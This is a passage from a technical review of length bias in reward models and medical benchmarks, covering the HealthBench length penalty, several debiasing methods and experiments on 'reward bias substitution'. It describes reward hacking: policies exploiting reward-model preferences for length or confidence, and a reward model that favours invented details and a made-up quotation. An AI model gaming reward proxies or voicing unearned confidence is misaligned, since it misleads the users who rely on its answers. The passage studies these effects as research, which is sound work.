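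Arena (2026) has also introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with checks of the claims in each answer, giving factual accuracy a weight of 25% by default. This could lower the score of an answer made longer by false statements. But the researcher's 4,000-word survey would do well, since every sentence in it may be true.

### The length adjustment in HealthBench

In 2026, OpenAI began adjusting scores on its medical benchmark, HealthBench, for answer length. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria that award points, and that needless length makes answers less useful to patients and clinicians. Developers could also raise scores by lengthening answers, without making the model any safer or more useful.

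The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) writes the adjustment as

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

where s is the ordinary rubric score from 0 to 1 and ℓ is the length of the final answer in characters. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, longer ones lose points and shorter ones gain them. OpenAI estimated c by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and measuring how much their scores rose with length. On the usual 100-point scale, the penalty for every 500 extra characters is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' use.

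On the main benchmark, the adjustment changed the order of OpenAI's own models:

| Model | Average characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

With the length penalty, GPT-5.1 fell from first to last. Its answers were about 1,300 characters longer than GPT-5's. At OpenAI's estimated rate, that should have added nearly 8 points, but its raw score was only 1.1 points higher. Much of the extra text evidently added little to the score, so the penalty seems reasonable in this case.

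The formula can be quite unfair to a single answer, because it penalizes a necessary warning as much as filler of the same length. It also rewards brevity regardless of content. On HealthBench Hard, an empty answer that earned no points would receive 15.7 after the adjustment, more than half of GPT-5.4's 29.1. The penalty also varies widely between sets of criteria. On HealthBench Consensus, where models already score around 95, it is only 0.20 points per 500 characters.

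Applying one of these length penalties to research reports would be a mistake. The researcher's 4,000-word survey has roughly 25,000 characters, so even the HealthBench Professional penalty would subtract about 68 points. OpenAI's models averaged under 5,000 characters on that benchmark, and no evidence suggests that the same linear relationship holds at five times the length.

### Who uses the HealthBench adjustment

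Other developers adopted the method within months. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares models on several medical benchmarks, applies it to each answer on HealthBench Professional before averaging. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives both raw and adjusted scores. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B scores 25.3 after adjustment and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41.2. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700, which implies raw scores of roughly 42 and 39. The adjustment therefore turned KMed-31B's lead of about 3 points into a deficit of about 16.

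*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates its own length-adjustment rate, 5.75 points per 1,000 characters, and sets the neutral length at the median of ten models' ordinary answers, which is 1,151 characters for its standardised cases. Answers with a safety-critical error stay at zero however short they are, which prevents one of the worst ways to gain points by being brief.

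Some developers now adjust the length of their systems' answers to suit the penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose answers averaged 4,383 characters on HealthBench Professional. Its developers instructed it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and never exceed 4,000, which cut the average to 2,789 and reduced the penalty by about 4.7 points. In their earlier data, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, because they left out required points. Answers between 2,000 and 3,000 characters scored 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 scored 0.71. The new target therefore lowers the rubric score only slightly, but the developers chose it to suit the benchmark's length penalty, and a clinician might prefer another length.

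### Whose judgement the methods rely on

Dubois and colleagues validated their correction against Chatbot Arena's public voters. They call the arena a "silver standard" because internet users may reward surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. LLM judges can have the same weakness, and controlling for length won't remove it. Feuer et al. (*Style Outweighs Substance*, 2025) found that judges' preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety or instruction following.

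Style control also starts from public votes, but LMSYS had no separate judgements to show that the corrected ranking was more accurate than the original. LMSYS showed only that the ranking changed and that length predicted votes.

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The physicians' checklists determine which content earns points, but the length penalty comes from the behaviour of OpenAI's models. The system card doesn't report asking physicians whether they preferred the answers that scored higher after the length adjustment.

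Only AdapAlpaca's validation is known to have included researchers, and they judged answers to everyday instructions, such as whether a tweet was offensive. Its longest references stop at 1,000 words, so it has none close in length to the 4,000-word survey. SciArena has researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions, but Zhao and colleagues used their length coefficient to describe the voters and didn't test whether a corrected score predicts which answer a researcher finds more useful.

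## How can the length bias be removed from the reward?

Developers can remove length bias by changing the preference pairs, the reward model, its scores, its internal activations or the policy's training objective. Most of these methods weaken the link between length and reward, but many also lower the scores of answers that are longer for a good reason. The main studies tested them on chatbot answers and mathematics solutions, not on long reports with citations.

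### Changing the preference pairs

Singhal and colleagues got mixed results from balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. One difficulty is that length and content usually change together, so a balanced dataset still doesn't show which of them decided a comparison. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers from a public preference dataset to make pairs in which only one of the two changes. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or cutting filler, while others changed the content but kept the length, such as by removing detail.

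Rewrites with the same meaning also provide a test for length bias. If a reward model prefers answer A to answer B, but reverses its preference when either answer changes only in length, then length probably decided the original comparison. Kim and colleagues computed

$$F(A,B) = \frac{\text{reversed preferences}}{\text{all comparisons with rewritten versions}}$$

and counted a pair as length-biased if F was above 0.5. By this test, 47% of 49,861 pairs were biased. They had selected pairs in which the recorded winner was the longer answer, so the share in ordinary data is probably lower.

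The biased pairs are then used to create new training examples. Suppose the reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B to A′, which has A's meaning and B's length. Kim and colleagues add one pair in which B is preferred to A′ and another in which A is preferred to A″, which is as long as A but has worse content.

A weakness of this design is that the label preferring B to A′ comes from the reward model's own scores, while the dataset's original label preferred A to B. If A was better because of its content, then A′, which makes the same points in fewer words, should also be better than B, and the new pair trains the reward model to prefer the worse response.

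The new pairs removed the preference for length. On Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people had chosen a much shorter answer, the reward model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%, so the corrected model picked the better answer there barely more often than chance.

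A policy trained on the corrected reward nevertheless improved. Its length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B on AlpacaEval was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained on the original reward, and its answers were little more than half as long. Its raw win rate also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%. The raw figure is more convincing because the judge usually favors longer answers. No longer rewarding filler may have been enough to help a weak 3-billion-parameter model.

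### Separating length inside the reward model

Two earlier methods train one part of the reward model to absorb the effect of length, then throw that part away. Shen and colleagues did this in 2023 with a product of experts, in which two models score each answer together:

$$\hat r(x,y) \;\propto\; r_{\text{main}}(x,y)\cdot r_{\text{bias}}(x,y)$$

The main expert is a large language model. The bias expert is much smaller, has a higher learning rate and receives input with random noise added, which should hide the meaning and leave simple patterns such as length. If the bias expert already predicts which answer was preferred, the main expert learns less from that pair. After training, only the main expert supplies rewards to the policy.

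In one experiment, a policy's answers averaged 513 in length before reinforcement learning, 586 after training with this reward and 689 after training with an ordinary one. People preferred the answers from the policy trained with this reward to those from the ordinary policy 57.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, though Shen and colleagues say the number of samples was limited.

The bias expert appears to have learned more than length. In tests with models of four sizes, its accuracy was always within one percentage point of the main expert's, and it reached 66.7% at the largest size. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the longer answer won about 58% of the test pairs in a version of the same dataset, so a model that always chose the longer answer would score only about 58%. Discarding the bias expert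 could therefore discard some useful judgement.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used a single reward model with two heads, which are final layers that each output a score. One head is meant to measure quality (Q) and the other length (L). Their sum has to predict which answer in a pair won:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}} = -\mathbb E\,\ln\sigma\big(r^Q_w + r^L_w - r^Q_l - r^L_l\big)$$

Here w is the winning answer and l the losing one. A second loss pushes the heads apart:

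$$\mathcal L_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r^Q,\ell)\big| - \rho(r^L,\ell)$$

where ℓ is the answer's length and ρ is the linear correlation within a training batch. This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score correlates with it perfectly. The policy then trains on the quality score alone.

Judging such a method by one policy's win rate can be misleading, because a different training setting might have produced longer answers and a higher score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore trained policies under many settings and compared the best score from an LLM judge at each average length. *ODIN* did better on this measure than an ordinary reward model with either a cap on rewards or a length penalty of a fixed amount per token, even though the search over those alternatives covered more settings.

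Like a length-controlled win rate, the quality score will underrate some good answers if better answers really are longer on average. A reward can also have zero linear correlation with length and still depend on it, for example by rising with length at first and then falling.

### Subtracting a curve from the score

A developer can also keep the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that every score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length:

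$$r(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

To estimate the bonus, they fit a smooth curve of reward on length to a large batch of scored answers. The curve's height at any length comes mostly from answers of similar length, and the method gives less weight to outliers. If f is the fitted curve, the corrected difference between two answers is

$$\hat\Delta = \big[r(x,y_1) - f(|y_1|)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) - f(|y_2|)\big]$$

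The corrected score therefore measures how good an answer is for its length. The next table uses invented rewards to show the correction applied to three replies to the researcher with two conflicting papers.

| Reply | Words | Reward | Typical reward at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The second one" | 3 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| Direct answer with reasons | 200 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
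| Survey | 4,000 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The correction ranks the direct answer above the survey, as the researcher would want. But it also ranks the three-word reply first, although that reply gives no reasons and the original reward had ranked it last. The method can make errors like this because it assumes that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones.

Huang and colleagues found that the correction raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points, with larger gains for models with a stronger length bias. They also used corrected scores to label preference pairs for DPO. The resulting policies had higher length-controlled win rates than policies trained on the original labels, in all four combinations of policy and reward model. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. However, Lamparth and colleagues later found that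 the correction can nearly remove the correlation between length and reward across all prompts without removing it among answers to the same prompt.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues build the curve into the reward model's training instead, in a method called FiMi-RM. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased. A small network f, which sees only an answer's length, then learns to predict the reward. Finally, the reward model trains on

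$$\mathcal L = -\mathbb E\,\ln\sigma(r_w - r_l) + \big|\rho\big(r, f(\ell)\big)\big|$$

so it has to predict the winners while avoiding any correlation with the length-based prediction. Training switches between the reward model and the small network every eight steps, which lets the network find any length pattern that remains.

The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. So a real reward model, unlike the toy length-only reward, doesn't necessarily add reward for every extra word. But the data were short dialogue replies, so the curve is weak evidence of how a reward model would score a 4,000-word report.

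The next table shows how often four reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the recorded labels.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

FiMi-RM had the most even accuracy between pairs where the shorter answer was preferred and pairs where the longer one was, but its overall accuracy was no better. It gained nearly nine points on the first group and lost seven on the second. Zhao, Cai and colleagues argue that the losses come from no longer using length as a shortcut. That probably explains some of them, but some of the longer answers may have been preferred because they were better.

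DPO policies trained on FiMi-RM's labels beat the starting model in 67.3% of comparisons, up from 61.7% with the ordinary reward model, while their average length fell from 254 tokens to 174. Zhao, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons, so the right correlation between reward and length may not be zero.

### Removing length from the activations

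A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, its activations, before computing a score. *One Bias After Another* removes the part of that list associated with verbosity. The researchers took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a language model write longer versions. They then averaged the activations for each group and used the difference as a direction:

$$p = \text{normalise}\big(\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}\big), \qquad h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

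Here h is the list of activations just before the final score. Subtracting its component along p stops changes in that direction from affecting the reward. The method doesn't retrain the reward model.

To test it, the researchers checked how often five reward models scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the verbose correct ones 477. A reward model that scored solutions only on correctness would do equally well with both kinds of correct solution.

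| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Concise correct, after | Verbose correct, before | Verbose correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

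The older DeBERTa model is biased toward longer answers. It did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, but chose the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was verbose. Removing the direction eliminated this apparent skill, which suggests that most of it came from length.

All four newer models have the opposite bias, toward concise answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the correct solution 81% of the time when it was concise and only 56% of the time when it was verbose. The four models' developers had used curated training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. This matters for research writing because a correct answer is more useful than a wrong one even when it is wordier.

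The correction narrowed AllenAI-Llama-8B's gap from 25 points to about 6, with no loss on concise solutions. Skywork-Llama-8B improved only slightly, and the change wasn't statistically significant.

The sign of the bias also depends on the test. On RewardBench 2, which covers more varied tasks, AllenAI-Llama-8B's rewards still rose with length, and removing the direction increased the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. For DeBERTa, removing it reduced the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07. A reward model can evidently favour longer answers in general and still penalise wordy solutions to mathematics problems, so a developer who measured the bias on only one of these tests might adjust the reward the wrong way.

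Removing the direction slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, from 70.1% to 69.3%. It raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when the reward models were used to choose the best of 64 mathematics solutions, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

For open-ended instructions, they computed a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt. These answers differ in content as well as length, so the new direction may include some of what makes a fuller answer useful. Research questions would have the same problem, because it is harder to lengthen a literature synthesis and check that it is still correct than to do the same with a mathematics solution.

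Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change individual neurons. They look for neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fix each of these neurons at its median value m*, so the comparison between two answers becomes

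$$\Delta = r(x,y_1;\,m^{*}) - r(x,y_2;\,m^{*})$$

Differences in those neurons can no longer affect the result. The changes involve under 2% of all neurons.

Shinoda and colleagues compared this with a length penalty and with Huang and colleagues' calibration. The table gives the results for FsfairX, a reward model that strongly favours long answers. In the RM-Bench benchmark, the better answer is the more elaborately styled one in easy pairs and the plainer one in hard pairs.

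| Correction | RewardBench, longer answer won | RewardBench, shorter answer won | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Calibration | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Neurons fixed | 95.3% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the usual trade-off between the two kinds of pair. For this reward model, the method avoids it mainly because it changed very little. Calibration had a much larger effect. It helped on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench it made the model prefer plain answers when it had previously preferred elaborate ones.

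Fixing the neurons still seems to have improved the labels that FsfairX and a smaller reward model, GRM, gave to training data. A Llama 3 policy had a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 47.5% when trained on GRM's original labels and 50.1% when trained on its labels after the correction. The average answer length barely changed, from 2,193 to 2,201 characters, so the improvement didn't come from shorter answers.

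### Penalising length in the policy's objective

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues put the length penalty into the policy's objective. The policy maximises reward minus α for every token, subject to the usual KL penalty. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by exp((r − α|y|)/β). Solving for the reward gives the ordinary DPO expression plus α|y|, so the loss becomes

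$$\mathcal L = -\mathbb E\,\ln\sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)$$

where Δ is the difference in implicit reward from ordinary DPO.

The extra term makes the policy learn more from pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen. At the start of training, Δ is zero and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. If α is 0.01, a chosen answer that is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one makes the extra term 2 and lowers the weight to 0.12, while one that is 200 tokens shorter raises the weight to 0.88. Park and colleagues report better length-controlled results with this term than with ordinary DPO.

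Like the HealthBench adjustment, however, the penalty treats evidence and filler of the same length alike, whatever the prompt.

### Adjusting the correction to the question

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that a uniform correction is a mistake because some questions call for longer answers. Their method, ALBM, has quality and length heads like ODIN's but doesn't discard the length score. A third head reads the prompt and decides how much that score should count:

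$$r(x,y) = r^{Q}(x,y) + g(x)\, r^{L}(x,y)$$

In principle, g(x) would be large for a request to explain a topic at length and close to zero for a question with a short answer.

Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT and measured how often each disagreed with the human label. Singhal and colleagues tried the "balanced data" method.

| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when shorter answer won | Errors when longer answer won |
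|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Balanced data and ODIN removed most of the correlation between reward and length but lowered accuracy. ALBM removed the correlation and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary reward model. That advantage may not be reliable, because with two other base models ALBM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model, though still more accurate than the other corrections.

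The policy trained with ALBM wrote answers with an average length of 228, compared with 261 for the policy trained with the ordinary reward and 206 for the one trained with ODIN. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy's answers to the ordinary policy's in 37% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary policy's in 28%, with the rest tied. It preferred the ODIN policy's answers to the ordinary policy's in 28% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 31%.

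These results don't show that ALBM recognises which questions need long answers. Bu and colleagues call a training or test example "length-sensitive" if the longer answer won and "length-neutral" if the shorter one won, regardless of the question. If a long answer to a narrow question won because the short one was wrong, the example would still count as length-sensitive.

Bu and colleagues also tested whether the correction varies with the subject, using questions from only four online forums, which covered academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They measured how much each reward model's accuracy depended on which answer was longer. ALBM's dependence on length followed the differences in human ratings across the forums more closely than the ordinary model's or ODIN's did.

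A length penalty needs to distinguish between narrow and broad research questions. A uniform penalty strong enough to stop a model from writing a survey in response to a narrow question, such as "Which of these two findings holds up?", would probably also cut useful material from the answer to a broad one, such as "What methods do people use in this field?"

ALBM's formula would handle only part of the problem, because it adjusts the weight on length to suit the prompt but doesn't separate useful length from padding. Suppose the length score is one point per 500 words, and the prompt weight is 0.1 for the narrow question and 0.8 for the broad one. On the narrow question, the 4,000-word survey gets only 0.76 points more for length than the 200-word reply, which a modest difference in quality could outweigh. On the broad question, a 4,000-word answer gets about 6 points more than a 200-word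 one, whether the extra words describe methods or repeat the introduction.

The prompt also may not contain enough information. A specialist and a new student could ask about the two papers in the same words, and a correction based only on the prompt would treat them the same.

### What the studies counted as success

The studies used different tests, and many relied on scores that have their own difficulties with length.

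| Method | Main tests of success |
|---|---|
| Pairs that vary length or content | RewardBench, comparisons won by shorter answers, AlpacaEval |
| Product of experts | Reward scores, human and LLM comparisons of dialogue replies |
| ODIN | Scores from an LLM judge at each answer length |
| Post-hoc calibration | RewardBench, rankings of language models, AlpacaEval and other benchmarks |
| FiMi-RM | Agreement with preference labels, AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, instruction following |
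| Direction removal | Correctness in mathematics, RewardBench 2, AlpacaEval |
| Fixed neurons | RewardBench, RM-Bench, AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, a test of truthfulness |
| Length-regularised DPO | Length-controlled comparisons |
| ALBM | Agreement with labels on WebGPT, length effects by forum, LLM comparisons |

A correction can seem to work on one measure and fail on another. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, a simple length penalty on GRM raised a Llama 3 policy's length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 44.5%, but lowered its raw win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. The raw rate may favour long answers, but Hu and colleagues showed that the controlled rate can overrate short ones. The evidence is better when both rates rise as answers get shorter, as they did for Zhao, Cai and colleagues and for Kim and colleagues.

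WebGPT, which Bu and colleagues used, is the closest of these tests to research writing because its answers draw on web searches, but they are short answers to general questions. Even the longest answers in Shinoda and colleagues' AlpacaEval tests averaged about 2,400 characters, roughly a tenth the length of the researcher's survey. The studies also corrected for length and formatting, not for the number of topics or citations, so a reward model could pass all of these tests and still give a higher score to an answer that mentions more of the literature than the question needs.

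## Does removing the length bias improve the answers?

Removing the length bias sometimes improves the answers. Several corrected rewards have produced answers that judges preferred. In one training experiment, however, a length penalty made a model less accurate and more confident. The scores that researchers usually report for a correction can't show this kind of failure.

Lamparth and colleagues call this failure reward bias substitution. A developer removes one bias from the reward, and the model then learns to exploit another bias correlated with the first.

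### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Length correlates with other features that affect a reward model's score. Models often write more when they are uncertain, because they add qualifications and alternatives. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and *One Bias After Another* found that they can score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. If the reward model also favours length, the extra words in a hedge partly offset the penalty for sounding unsure. If the developer removes the reward for length, only the penalty remains, and the policy learns to leave the hedge out.

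The KL formula gives an exact result in a simple case. Suppose the reward is aL + bC + wQ, where L is length, C is expressed confidence and Q is true quality, each measured in standard deviations. If all three are normally distributed across the starting model's answers, removing the length term changes the best policy's average confidence and quality by

$$\Delta C = -\frac{a\,\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta Q = -\frac{a\,\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

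where ρ_LC and ρ_LQ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality among the starting model's answers. Let a be 1 and β be 4. If longer answers tend to be less confident (ρ_LC = −0.5) and somewhat better (ρ_LQ = 0.3), the correction raises confidence by 0.125 standard deviations and lowers quality by 0.075. If longer answers tend to be worse, the same correction improves quality.

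Replies that agree with the user may also tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. Disagreeing politely probably takes more words. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement, although the evidence is only a correlation.

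### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO. The rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the recent reward models tested in *One Bias After Another*, minus a length penalty:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

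Here n_tok is the number of tokens in the answer. With λ at 8, cutting 100 tokens adds 8 points to the reward, regardless of what those tokens contained. The researchers trained four policies with different random seeds at each of three λ values: 0, 4 and 8. Each policy trained for 600 steps on general chat prompts.

They measured length on new chat prompts and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. The model also gave a probability that each of its TriviaQA answers was right.

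| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Open-ended accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence ranks right above wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence gives no information about whether an answer is correct. Under the strongest penalty, this probability fell, the model got more questions wrong, and it became slightly more confident in its answers. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, which suggests that the penalty caused them. A test of whether the model abandons its answers when a user objects showed no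 significant change.

Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the strongest one. The fall in accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 extra points. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution because quality fell while confidence, which they treat as irrelevant to quality, rose. That classification doesn't require the rise in confidence to have caused the wrong answers, and they didn't test whether it had. They also didn't measure whether the penalised model declined to answer more often.

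The strongest penalty cut answers by 34 tokens, though training without a penalty had lengthened them by only 12, so the experiment is a severe test in that respect. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as the starting model's, and accuracy was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.57), which doesn't show a clear loss. At λ = 8, the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the harm is clear but its size is uncertain. A developer who only wanted to undo the growth in length might have avoided most of the harm.

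The evaluation also lacks the most direct comparison, a judgment of whether the shortened answers to the chat prompts were better or worse than the longer ones. The loss appeared on trivia questions, which can be answered in a few words.

A penalty on this reward model might also strengthen features other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit which found that the model rewards invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official, either of which would be worse than padding in a research report.

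### What a synthesis loses without its hedges

Suppose the larger replication that settles the researcher's question tested only adults. A careful reply would say that the second finding holds up in adults but that nobody has repeated the study in children. The shorter, more confident reply, "The second finding holds up," would mislead a researcher who works with children.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) looks for this kind of loss in summaries by ten models. It counts a summary as overgeneralised if, for example, it turns a finding about particular participants into a general claim, or puts a past-tense result ("the drug reduced pain") into the present tense ("the drug reduces pain"). Such changes save few words or none, so a length penalty alone would barely encourage them, but a reward that also favours confidence might.

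Hedges also help readers decide what to check. A researcher can't verify sixty citations, and will usually start with the claims the text marks as doubtful. If expressed confidence no longer matches accuracy, the researcher will spend some of that time checking correct claims and miss wrong ones.

Telling a model to be brief can make it less accurate, even with no change to the reward. *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark, found that most models tended to spread more misinformation when instructed to be concise. To see whether their LLM judges were just favoring longer answers, the researchers checked 100 verdicts by hand, half of them on concise answers, and found three errors in each half. Judge bias is therefore an unlikely explanation. The models may do worse because correcting a false premise takes more words than going along with it.

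Short answers can also look more accurate than they are. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared one-sentence answers with detailed ones on 50 questions and scored how well the supplied sources supported them. The short answers scored 0.179 higher, but they contained fewer claims for the judge to reject, and the detailed answers scored higher after an adjustment for length. A study that shortens a model's answers and then reports fewer errors may have the same problem.

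### A correction that worked only on average

Lamparth and colleagues also retested Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration, which fits a curve predicting reward from length and subtracts it from the reward. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt from a small Llama model, then used each of five reward models to select the best answer with and without the correction.

Across all answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, the correction nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, reducing its average size from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and the correction worked much less well within prompts. The table shows the average within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column shows the length-controlled win rate of answers picked with the correction against those picked without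 it.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 | 51.2% |

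The correction helped the older model, which initially had the strongest bias. For the four recent models, it left a preference for shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K. The correlation with length became stronger for three of the four on AlpacaEval and for all four on GSM8K.

A correction can remove the overall correlation between length and reward and still create a bias within each prompt. In an invented example, a reward model scores two answers to a narrow question and two to a broad one. The best-fitting straight line through the four rewards rises by one point per 100 words, so the correction subtracts one point for every 100 words in an answer.

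| Question | Words | Reward | Subtracted | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Narrow | 200 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Broad | 500 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Broad | 600 | 5.4 | 6.0 | −0.6 |

The corrected reward has zero correlation with length across all four answers, but the correction introduced a harmful bias toward the shorter answer to each question. The longer answer used to score 0.2 points higher than the shorter one, and now it scores 0.8 points lower. The slope came almost entirely from the difference between the two questions, since answers to the broad question were longer and also scored higher. That difference has no effect on training or selection, because adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt doesn't change how those answers compare.

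The effects on the chosen answers were small and mixed. Win rates ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%. The largest loss was in mathematics, where the correction lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks from 71.5% to 67.9%. The retest used one standard setting for every reward model, as Huang and colleagues had, and tuning it might have helped.

Removing the length direction from the activations did better in the same retest. The corrected picks won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four of the reward models, but only 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The method estimates this direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, which probably explains much of its advantage. Lamparth and Daniel Fein co-wrote both this retest and the paper that introduced the method, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

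Averages can also hide opposite biases within a single task. *Unlocking the Critic* corrected a score for mathematics answers and found that the corrected score still fell with length among correct answers (a correlation of −0.26) and rose with length among incorrect ones (0.22). Training changed the length of answers according to whatever dependence on length remained. Answers got shorter at one end of the range of correction strengths and longer at the other, and accuracy gains disappeared at both ends.

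### What a fixed test set can't show

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a failed one, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer in the set.

The proof keeps the reward, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the starting model. Every test score then stays the same too. But the formulas for ΔC and ΔQ depend on correlations among the starting model's own answers, so the trained policies can differ in four ways:

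| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Result of removing the length term |
|---|---|---|
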